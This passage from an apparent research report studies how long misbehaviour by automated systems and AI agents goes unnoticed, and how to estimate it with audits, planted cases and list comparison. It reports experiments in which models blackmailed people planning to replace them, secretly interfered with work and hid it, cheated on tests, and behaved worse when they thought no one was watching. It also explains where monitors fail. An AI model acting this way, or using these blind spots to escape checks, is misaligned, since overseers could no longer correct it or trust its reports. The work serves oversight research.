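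In a gray failure, a system looks healthy to some observers and faulty to others. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) gives the example of a service that works perfectly when engineers test it from inside their data centre, even though an overloaded firewall has kept users from reaching it for an hour. Li and Huang (2024), in *Gray Failure*, argue that major breakdowns in cloud computing tend to come from subtle faults like this, because a cloud company has plenty of spare machines but can replace only the parts it knows have failed.

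Adding spare equipment can even make matters worse, as StorageMojo's *How high redundancy can hurt availability* (2017) explains in its account of research at Microsoft. If each network switch has a 1% chance of silently losing messages and a large request has to use every switch, the chance that at least one is faulty is about 10% with ten switches and about 33% with 40. Spare switches help when a broken one shuts down and the others take over, but a faulty switch that appears healthy keeps receiving traffic.

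Users can see a firewall failure of this kind more easily than engineers can. In the hypothetical shop, by contrast, only someone inside could see the widened permissions. Neither customers' complaints nor internal tests alone would catch both problems.

### Knight Capital and a failure that everyone saw

Staff at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, noticed almost immediately that their automated system was failing. On 1 August 2012, the system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

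A technician had copied new software to seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but programmers had moved that counter in 2005 without testing the function again. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders.

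Senior staff noticed the huge holdings building up when the market opened. They had no automatic way to stop the trading when it passed the firm's limits, and no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made things worse by activating Power Peg there too.

Knight had also received a warning before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

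Even this failure came from an error that had gone unnoticed in Power Peg for seven years. The error did no harm until the function ran again. An agent's unnecessary permission could likewise be harmless until an intruder used it, and someone who counted only from the break-in would think the problem had been discovered very quickly.

### How long each failure lasted

The table puts the longest failures first. Some durations depend on what one counts as the start or the discovery.

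| Failure | Why it lasted | Duration | Detection route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon's false shortfalls | The Post Office rejected complaints | About 20 years, up to the High Court ruling | People harmed, then a lawsuit |
| Patients missing from screening lists | Few people noticed a missing invitation | About 16 years | People affected |
| Missed breast-screening invitations | Reports did not cover the ages in question | Up to 9 years, for about 5,000 women | Officials checking new data for another purpose |
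| Missing thyroid reminder | The decline was gradual | 39 months | Chance, during a demonstration |
| Missing lead reminder | Doctors did not expect to see it | 850 days, with discovery over a year later | A review of old counts |
| MiDAS fraud findings | Officials saw the findings as a success | 22 months of full automation | People harmed, their lawyers and state reviews |
| Silent data corruption | Processors reported no error | Often months to trace | Application faults and special tests |
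| Unneeded heart-drug reminders | The cause was hard to find | 19 days | Users, almost immediately |
| Absurd reminders after an upgrade | Users saw them at once | A few days | Users, immediately |
| Royal Majesty | Most checks used the same GPS data | About 33 hours | The grounding |
| FirstEnergy's alarm failure | No alarms looked like no problems | Part of an afternoon | At the latest, the blackout |
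| Gray failure behind a firewall | Internal tests showed a healthy service | An hour in the example | Users |
| Knight Capital | Staff saw it but could not stop it | 45 minutes | Staff watching the firm's holdings |

Six of the failures lasted more than a year. The people affected exposed three of them, and staff found the thyroid and breast-screening faults while doing something else. Only the lead reminder fault was found by deliberately searching for that kind of fault, and that search began because staff had found the thyroid fault by chance. Similarly, Anthropic began searching its old test runs after OpenAI announced that its own agents had carried out an attack.

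No automatic alarm exposed any of the six cases. Alarms can still be useful, since a fault that sets one off on its first day never becomes a long case. But the six cases suggest that waiting for existing alarms is a poor way to find a fault they have already missed.

### Whether more observers or more logs would have helped

Extra observers help only if they can see something the existing ones cannot. Suppose each officer on a ship has a 50% chance of noticing an error. Three officers with independent information would all miss it only 12.5% of the time. If they all read the same faulty display, adding officers changes nothing. The Royal Majesty's lookouts had independent information, but the officer who received their reports didn't use it.

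Plenty of people saw Horizon's failures, and many of them complained. But the branch operators mainly needed an independent investigator with access to the system's records and the power to overrule the Post Office. That could have shortened the case far more than additional complaints, though these might eventually have embarrassed the Post Office.

More records would have helped in only some of the cases. National data exposed the breast-screening problem, and routine rereading exposed the corrupted disks. But the Boston hospital already had daily counts of its reminders, and Knight's staff already had the emails. Neither organization had a person or program comparing those records with what should have happened.

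Such a comparison can take very little work. The hospital could have expected about 208 lead reminders a day, so a program that checked for sudden drops would have raised an alarm within days. The same program would probably have missed the thyroid fault, because the number of reminders fell slowly. A nightly test with an invented patient would have caught it. Wright and colleagues recommend automatic monitoring, as well as tests of existing rules whenever staff change the system.

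These methods would also work for some agents. A security team could give its agent an obviously suspicious login each night and check that an analyst hears about it. In the hypothetical shop, no expected output goes missing when an agent gains permissions, so a program could instead compare the agent's permissions each morning with a list the owner had approved. This would reduce the detection lag to less than a day without anyone reading the full log, provided the agent could not change the list.

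### Failures missing from the list

Like the incident databases, this list contains only failures that somebody found. Wright happened to choose the thyroid reminder for his demonstration. If he had chosen another, the thyroid fault might have continued for years, and the lead fault might never have been found. The review of 201 graphs could also have missed other gradual declines.

Known cases also make failures seem shorter-lived than they are. If 100 failures each have a 20% chance of discovery every year, and another 100 each have a 2% chance, people will find about 67 of the first group and ten of the second within five years. A historian counting these cases would conclude that hard-to-find failures were rare. The ten known cases would have taken about three years to find on average, but half of all such failures would stay hidden for more than 34 years.

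Fame biases the list in the opposite direction, because writers remember a failure that lasted 20 years or cost $460 million and forget thousands of faults that engineers fixed within hours. These cases therefore can't show what share of automated failures stays hidden or how long a typical one lasts, but they do show that serious failures can continue for years in organisations with trained staff and, in several cases, detailed records.

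None of these systems had aims of its own, so we can learn from them about how failures are detected, but almost nothing about how a machine might conceal them. Only people, such as the Post Office managers who defended Horizon's data, concealed failures. Agents may be easier to investigate in one respect, because they often write down their reasoning, while Power Peg left no explanation of its actions.

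But a broken rule fails the same way whoever is watching, so the thyroid reminder failed for Wright just as it had for the hospital's doctors. An agent that could recognise a demonstration might have produced the reminder for the test patients and still omitted it for the real ones.

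## Experiments on human overseers and on models that believe they are unobserved

The forecast depends on human presence making misbehaviour more visible, and the calculations so far have mostly used the same rate of misbehaviour whether or not an agent expects anyone to notice. Experiments can test both assumptions. Moving agents to unattended work removes little protection if people miss most misbehaviour even when they are looking, but a great deal if agents behave worse when they think nobody is watching.

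### Why people miss what automation does

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of an operator's job makes the rest of it harder. Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch for rare failures and take over when one happens. People are bad at this, because their attention to a display on which almost nothing happens fades within about half an hour. They are also badly prepared to take over, because people lose skills they don't use and the machine now does the work. If a company installed the machine because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator can hardly check them as they happen.

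Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. In the hypothetical shop, an engineer who hasn't configured a server by hand for a year would be slower to notice that restarting a program doesn't require wider permissions.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people notice an automatic system's failures. Volunteers used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for faults, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Those with constant reliability noticed about 33% of the system's failures, compared with about 82% for those whose system kept changing.

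Volunteers detected faults well when that was their only task, however steady the automation was. They missed failures when they had other work and no particular reason to worry about the automation, so poor eyesight and laziness don't fully explain the misses. Someone supervising an agent that has behaved well for a month is usually in the same position.

### How many errors people catch

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

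In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could correct it while it worked. Sixteen of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant added two side dishes to a pizza order and read in the agent's log that all three items were in the basket, when it contained only two.

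The last study measured detection more directly. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. Four of the answers came with Magentic-UI's usual record of its steps, and the other four came with a redesigned record that also listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

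Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the usual record and 77% with the new one, but they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each. The improvement came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the usual record. The new record helped people find errors about 40 seconds sooner, but it also raised their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

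With only 24 wrong answers per display, the 54% could easily be off by 20 percentage points. It may also be too high for ordinary work, because these participants knew their job was to look for mistakes and half of what they saw was wrong. Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands in a coding agent's work. On the other hand, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used other people's questions, and users might know more about their own tasks.

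A separate study of three ways to summarise the agent's work suggests why people accept wrong answers. Participants who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong, compared with 65% for those who saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The displays came with different questions, so the gap is only suggestive. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's procedure looked reasonable, as restarting a hung program probably would to the shop's owner.

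Professional programmers also take shortcuts when overseeing agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. Most used agents every day. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and when they looked at its log, they skimmed it. Some took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. They did most of their checking at the end, when many assumed that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed the tests. An agent may have written some of those tests.

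These interviews suggest that having a programmer at the screen adds less visibility than it seems to, at least while the agent is working. They did not measure how many errors the developers missed.

How carefully the developers checked the code depended partly on who else would rely on it. One developer, whose code was part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues would expect explanations at meetings. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. This pattern would give agents more freedom where fewer people depend on the result, which resembles the forecast. But a faulty prototype also does less harm, so low stakes could again explain the autonomy.

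### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Permission requests wear people down, an effect called approval fatigue, and the agent takes over the work that used to keep their judgement sharp. If developers then train later models on people's approvals, careless ones could teach those models that unwanted actions are acceptable.

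On this view, an agent's work becomes less visible over time even if the same person stays at the same screen. The rise in automatic approvals among experienced users would fit this but does not prove it.

Much of the evidence for the argument comes from people using AI to write or make decisions, and from programmers describing their own experience. The evidence is weaker on whether supervising an agent for months makes someone miss more of its errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants missed nearly half of the wrong answers in hour-long sessions, which left little time for their skills to decay. The task's difficulty may explain most of these misses. If so, rotating overseers, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, would help less than giving them work that is easier to check.

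The best counter-evidence comes from the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. Some listed things that the agent must never delete, and many divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately. A ban on deleting a database works equally well at any hour, however many approvals the engineer has given that day. But other developers kept the default settings, and several felt that they had little control over what an agent did.

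Some people also check carefully when they have the time and a reason to, like the software maintainer who refused an agent's malicious code in July. Approval fatigue is therefore a stronger argument against asking people to approve every step than against human oversight in general.

This means that when agents move to back-end work, the main check lost is probably the customers and colleagues who have to live with the results, rather than the person approving commands. Customers and colleagues can notice a mistake without following the agent's steps or staying alert for hours.

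### Models that suspect a test

In 2025, Anthropic tested how models behaved as agents in fictional companies when someone planned to replace them. In one scenario, the model had compromising information about that person, and models from several developers often used blackmail. The blogger thezvi reports in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic found its model Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it thought it was really deployed, and in 6.5% of those in which it thought it was in a test.

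That gap is large but hard to interpret. The model judged for itself whether each run was real, rather than being randomly assigned a belief, so whatever made a run seem more realistic could also have made blackmail seem more useful. A model might also believe that a company is real and that its security staff read every email. The experiment therefore provides only indirect evidence about how a model's belief that it is being observed affects its behaviour.

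Anthropic's researchers said they had also forced models to choose between failure and harm, while real deployments usually offer better alternatives (Fortune, 2025). The rates are out of date too, because Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour.

A newer experiment did not find the same pattern. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed 12 models in a simulated AI company, each as a research agent working on an experiment it had reasons to object to, and ran the scenario 20 times per model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In 12 of the 20 runs, it wrote that it might be in a test.

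| Experiment | Behaviour | Runs the model took for real, or raised no suspicion | Runs the model took for a test, or voiced suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Blackmail | 55% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Concealed interference | 4 of 8 (50%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |

There were so few Gemini runs that a true difference of 30 percentage points in either direction would be unsurprising. A gap as large as the one in 2025 would be surprising, so suspicion of a test does not seem to restrain every model equally. The two experiments also sorted their runs differently. Claude judged whether its situation was real, while Lynch and colleagues looked for runs in which Gemini raised the possibility of a test. A model could suspect a test without writing it down, so some of the eight runs counted as unsuspecting may be misclassified.

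Gemini concealed its interference more often than the other models did, and it also most often suspected that it was being tested. Lynch and colleagues could not rule out that it did both because it recognised that the scenario was artificial. If so, the concealment would be weaker evidence of how Gemini behaves in ordinary work.

Visibility can also change the form of misbehaviour without preventing it. In one run, Gemini's written reasoning shows it expected that if it stopped the experiment openly, its colleagues would notice and restart it, so it interfered secretly. Having people around also meant that someone could question it, and it admitted the interference only when the project leader asked direct questions.

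Concealment was rare among the other models. Across all 240 runs, the models made about 100 unauthorised interventions and told the team about all but 12, of which 11 were Gemini's. People who relied on the agents' own reports would have missed more than half of Gemini's interventions.

### When fewer observers mean more misbehaviour

If some models do behave worse when they think they are unobserved, low visibility has two effects. It hides a larger share of the misbehaviour, and there is more misbehaviour to hide. For N tasks with misbehaviour rate q and detection probability p, the expected number of hidden cases is

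N·q·(1 − p)

Moving an agent to work that few people watch lowers p. If the agent can tell that it is less likely to be caught, q may rise as well.

The table compares 10,000 tasks in three invented cases.

| Case | Chance of detection | Misbehaviour rate | Total cases | Noticed | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 80% | 1% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Server work, same behaviour | 20% | 1% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
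| Server work, worse behaviour when unobserved | 20% | 4% | 400 | 80 | 320 |

In the last case, people notice the same number of problems in server work as in customer service, so a manager comparing the two counts could not tell that the server agents had 16 times as many hidden cases.

Ordinary inspections could miss the difference too. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of its tasks when it thinks nobody will look, and in 0.1% when it expects an inspection. It would have about a 74% chance of passing 300 announced inspections in a row. By the rule of three, the inspector would then put the rate below 1%. An inspector can avoid this problem by choosing which tasks to inspect after the agent has finished them, provided the agent can't guess which ones.

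q depends on what the agent believes about being observed, which may differ from how closely anyone is watching. A server agent might behave as if it were unobserved even though an automated reader checks its every command. Another might behave well because its instructions mention an audit that nobody carries out. An agent with no tendency to pursue unwanted aims has no reason to change its behaviour when it believes it is observed, and ordinary mistakes should be about as common whether or not anyone is watching.

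Misbehaviour that people miss may also spread to other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammates' work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

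Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% went on to cheat on a different problem, where they had no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, but only 2% of the others did.

Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw the cheat went on to cheat themselves. Vaid concludes that detection is not enough once other agents have seen the cheat. The experiments did not compare agents that expected a human to read their work with agents that expected nobody to, so they are not direct evidence of how agents behave when they believe they are unobserved. But they give another reason to care about detection lag, since a cheat that stays in a shared record for a month has longer to spread than one removed within an hour.

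### Differences between models

The choice of model could matter more than who is watching. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

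One of the scenarios closely resembles work in IT operations. An agent had to free space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The other team would eventually notice the file was missing but might not find out why.

Rates also vary a lot between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide enough to make the order of the best few models uncertain (the 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%), but they can't account for a gap of 62 percentage points. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

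Suppose a company's server agents cheat in 0.8% of tasks and staff notice one case in five. Cheating then goes unnoticed in about 0.6% of tasks. If its customer service agents cheat in 62.8% of tasks and people notice four cases in five, cheating goes unnoticed in about 12.6%. Customer service would have about 20 times the rate of unnoticed cheating, even though its cheating is more visible. Anyone comparing the two kinds of work therefore needs to know which models do each.

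The four open-weight (downloadable) models in the test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. If companies prefer such models for their most sensitive systems, some of the least visible agents could run on models that cheat fairly often.

### What staged settings cannot show

A low score may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test, but the score doesn't show whether it does. If GPT-6.2 Astra behaved well because it suspected that Gray Swan was testing it, the 0.8% would understate the rate in real work.

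Scores also depend on how well the researchers detect misbehaviour. UK AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, counting any case in which a model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules prohibited. UK AISI treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor could miss some cases. Researchers can miss misbehaviour in a laboratory for some of the same reasons that a company misses it in a data centre.

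A bigger difficulty is that researchers choose scenarios in which misbehaviour is likely. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and they adjusted their scenario while testing it on some of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. They warn that a model with a low rate might have done worse in a slightly different version. Their 55% rate of concealed interference for Gemini applies to that scenario alone. At the same rate, a million real tasks would produce about five or six cases if one task in 100,000 offered a similar conflict, and 550 if one in 1,000 did. Staged experiments can't establish which frequency is closer to the truth.

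The experiments on people have the opposite problem, because they show participants far more errors than a real overseer would see. Someone who knows that half of the answers are wrong has good reason to keep checking, but an engineer who has approved 5,000 harmless commands in a row has much less reason to. An hour in a laboratory cannot reproduce that experience.

A company could test whether its own server agents misbehave less when they expect their work to be reviewed. It could tell a randomly chosen half of them that staff will review their work, tell the other half nothing, and then search both sets of logs equally thoroughly. If the misbehaviour rate were 1% with the notice and 2% without it, about 2,300 tasks in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

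## Estimating misbehaviour that no one reported

The number of reported incidents can fall while agents misbehave as often as before, because companies have moved them to different work. Suppose agents misbehave 1,000 times a year, and people notice half of the cases in customer service but only 5% of those in server management. At first, 80% of the cases happen in customer service and the rest in server management. Then companies put more agents on server work, and customer service's share drops to 40%. The number of cases people notice falls from 410 to 230 a year, although the total is still 1,000.

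| Situation | Customer service | Server management | True total | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 800 cases, 400 noticed | 200 cases, 10 noticed | 1,000 | 410 |
| After the shift | 400 cases, 200 noticed | 600 cases, 30 noticed | 1,000 | 230 |
| After the shift, with twice as many cases | 800 cases, 400 noticed | 1,200 cases, 60 noticed | 2,000 | 460 |

Reports fall by 44% even though the agents behave no better. If cases of misbehaviour also double, reports are only 12% higher than before the shift.

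Counting reports separately for each kind of work removes part of the distortion. Reports from server management triple from 10 to 30, in line with the true rise from 200 to 600 incidents. This works only while the chance of detecting misbehaviour within each kind of work stays the same. Readers would still underestimate the problem in server management, which produces 13% of the reports after the shift but 60% of the misbehaviour.

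Something similar may have happened with human intruders. Mandiant reports that organisations discovered 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% in 2024, which suggests they were getting better at detection. But the median intrusion went unnoticed for longer, largely because Mandiant handled more long-running intrusions.

### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many cases of misbehaviour two independent searches both missed:

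N = n₁·n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases on the two lists, m is the number on both and N is the estimated total. If an automated monitor finds 60 cases, staff report 20 and 15 are on both lists, N is 80. The monitor found 15 of the 20 cases that staff reported, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all cases, its 60 cases imply a total of 80. The lists contain 65 different cases between them, so both missed an estimated 15.

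Software engineers have long used this method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper about a computer-checked proof. The paper also gives a version that works better for small numbers, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1. With that version, the estimated total in this example is 79.

For example, Wang, Zhu and colleagues found 16 incidents with "agent" in the title in one archive of AI incidents and 20 in another, with six in both. The formula gives a total of about 53 such incidents, of which the archives hold 30. But both archives depend mostly on published reports, so the estimate covers only the sort of incident that attracts publicity. Another study, which defined incidents differently, found 698 in users' posts on X, which suggests that the estimate leaves out many incidents.

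The formula assumes that being on one list does not change a case's chance of being on the other. Obvious cases usually violate this assumption, because the staff and the monitor both find them easily. If there were also 120 permission changes that neither the monitor nor the staff could recognise, the lists would still contain 60 and 20 cases, with 15 in common. The estimate would still be 80, but the true total would be 200.

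OpenAI's monitor for coding agents flagged every case that employees reported independently, so m equals n₂ and the formula reduces to N = n₁, which implies that the monitor missed nothing. If employees had reported 20 cases, the rule of three would put the monitor's miss rate below about 15% for the kind of case employees notice. The perfect match doesn't limit the miss rate for cases that employees don't notice.

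A second AI monitor is a poor substitute for the employees. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Choosing models from different families helps somewhat, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that it did not remove their shared blind spot. Two similar monitors would therefore flag mostly the same cases, which would make the estimated total too low.

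Some misbehaviour is invisible to anyone who reads one transcript at a time. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives the example of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. A poor result looks the same whether the model couldn't do better or chose not to, so a monitor has to compare it with another run. In Xu's experiment, monitors that had to imagine the other run were right 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing, while those given a real one were right 90.0% of the time.

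Poor record-keeping, by contrast, raises the estimate. If staff describe five of the 15 shared cases so vaguely that nobody can match them with the monitor's entries, m falls to 10 and the estimate rises from 80 to 120. False alarms also raise it, because they lengthen the monitor's list without adding to the overlap. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attackers had hijacked 2% of the agents. People therefore have to confirm the monitor's cases before using them in the formula.

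Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on agents' actions by replaying recorded sessions on a system that kept a true count of the actions and interrupting the programs that delivered the logs. In the main test, about 7% of actions reached no log. Theodoro estimated the total by comparing the logs with the state the agents left the system in, and the estimate's 95% range included the true total in 269 of 277 runs.

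That 97% success rate excludes 23 runs that Theodoro set aside, mostly because of timing faults. If all 23 count as failures, the rate is 90%, too close to the study's 90% target to show that the method met it.

Comparing the logs with the final state made the range more likely to include the true number. When Theodoro used only two kinds of log, the range included the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, because the same interruptions had damaged both kinds. In the hypothetical shop, a permission that had changed without a log entry would show that the log was incomplete.

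But a final state doesn't show changes that an agent later reversed. In an earlier simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that were missing from the final state, and the estimate's range then included the true number only 19% of the time. Nothing in the results indicated a problem. An agent that widened its permissions, used them and then restored the old settings could cause this kind of error. The method also estimates only how many actions are missing, so someone would still have to judge which actions were unwanted.

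### Random audits

Auditors can estimate how often agents misbehave, including cases no one reported, by closely examining a random sample of tasks. If they find misbehaviour in six of 600 tasks, the estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 2.2%. In 100,000 tasks, that would be roughly 400 to 2,200 cases.

Rare misbehaviour is expensive to find by auditing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work is faulty. If one task in 1,000 is faulty, reaching the same chance takes about 4,600. At $100 each, those audits would cost $460,000.

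Auditors can reduce their workload by sampling more heavily from the actions that worry them most. In an example from *ProxyGuard* (2026), 2% of records belong to the group of interest, so auditors who sample at random have to screen about 25,000 records to find 500 from that group. If a company's logs already label permission changes, auditors can select 500 of them directly, then weight the results by the share of all actions that are permission changes. Some audits should still be random, as *Comprehension Audits* recommends, so that trends reflect the agents' behaviour and not the auditors' changing suspicions.

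Auditors also make mistakes, and a company can correct for them by testing auditors on tasks whose correct classification it knows:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of bad tasks that an auditor flags, and specificity is the share of good tasks that the auditor passes. *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026), a study of image recognition, used this correction for two reviewers. One had a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.94.

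Such a reviewer would flag about 69 of 1,000 agent tasks if ten were bad. The formula corrects that 6.9% to the true rate of 1%. But if the company had wrongly measured the reviewer's specificity as 0.93, the formula would give a rate slightly below zero. When misbehaviour is rare, a small error in measuring reviewers' accuracy can shift the estimate by as much as the true rate.

An audit also provides no information about agents missing from the records. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) lists omitted groups among the problems its statistical monitor can't detect, along with undeclared bias in the choice of cases. If a company runs 5% of its agents on local machines that keep no central log, a flawless audit of the other 95% could miss the worst misbehaviour.

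Companies might also try to look better in audits than they are. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates tactics such as delay, cherry-picking and letting standards slip between audits. Auditors can make it harder to let standards slip by drawing tasks from the whole year after it has ended.

### Planted test cases

A company can measure detection probability directly by planting cases. It could widen 100 permissions without telling the people who normally watch for such changes, then count how many they notice. If they notice 30, the detection probability is about 30%, give or take nine percentage points.

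The company can then estimate how many real cases occurred from the number its staff noticed. If they noticed 12 real permission changes of the same kind that year, the true number was probably about 40. Allowing for uncertainty in the 30% detection rate gives a range of 31 to 57, and the true range is wider because 12 is a small number of cases.

Planting cases costs much less than auditing thousands of tasks. But the company has to make sure that no intruder can use a planted permission, and staff who investigate a planted case have less time for real ones. Staff may also pay more attention than usual if they learn that a test is under way.

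The main weakness of planting cases is that they may be easier to spot than real ones. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of paid testers, for example, were clearly dangerous. Planting several kinds of case helps. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted different kinds of error into research manuscripts, such as a number that contradicted the results and a claim stronger than the evidence. A company could similarly plant blatant permission changes, plausible ones and some that unfold over several steps, and report a detection probability for each. It still couldn't plant kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has imagined.

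### Searching old logs

A company can also search its old logs for misbehaviour that nobody noticed at the time. The result is a minimum count of cases, and comparing it with the earlier count shows how many the company originally missed. Anthropic's July review of its own test runs was one such search, and the company later learned that it was incomplete.

*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began the review on 23 July. A week later, Anthropic disclosed the three incidents it had found. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on AI agents for the search. The agents missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. In August, staff came across those transcripts while preparing material for METR and found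 a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

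Finding all four incidents again is encouraging but weak evidence that no others remain. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. And Claude was reviewing transcripts from other Claude models, so the reviewer and the models it reviewed might share blind spots.

No search can cover logs that a company has deleted. Mandiant reports that intruders using one kind of malicious software stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. By the time organisations discovered such an intrusion, they had deleted the record of how it began. If the shop kept its logs for 90 days and an intruder used the widened permissions after six months, the owner might never learn that the agent had widened them.

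### Correcting for reporting delay

Recent months usually seem to have had fewer cases than they did because some haven't been discovered yet. Researchers can correct for this if they know how long discovery usually takes. For example, of all the cases that people eventually discover, they might find half in the quarter when they happen, 30% in the next quarter and 20% in the one after that.

| When the misbehaviour happened | Cases known at the end of September | Share normally known by then | Estimated final count |
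|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 80 | 100% | 80 |
| April to June | 64 | 80% | 80 |
| July to September | 40 | 50% | 80 |

The number of known cases falls by half over the year, but the estimated total does not change. The correction takes almost no extra work if companies record both when each case happened and when someone discovered it.

The correction covers only cases that people eventually discover, and it assumes that the delays stay the same. If a better monitor found more cases in their first quarter, the correction would overestimate misbehaviour because detection had become faster. A schedule based only on faster discoveries would also make no allowance for very long delays, such as the roughly seven months that Anthropic's January incident took to surface.

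### Corporate fraud and a collapsed auditor

Fraud researchers have had to estimate hidden cases for much longer. In 2001, the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal that soon destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large US public companies had used Andersen and had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched their accounts for similar fraud.

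Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated this as a natural experiment, an event that happens to expose one of two similar groups to different conditions. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. To rule out any effect of the scandal on companies' willingness to cheat, they counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

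If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's clients, then

normal detection probability = share exposed at other companies / share exposed at former Andersen clients

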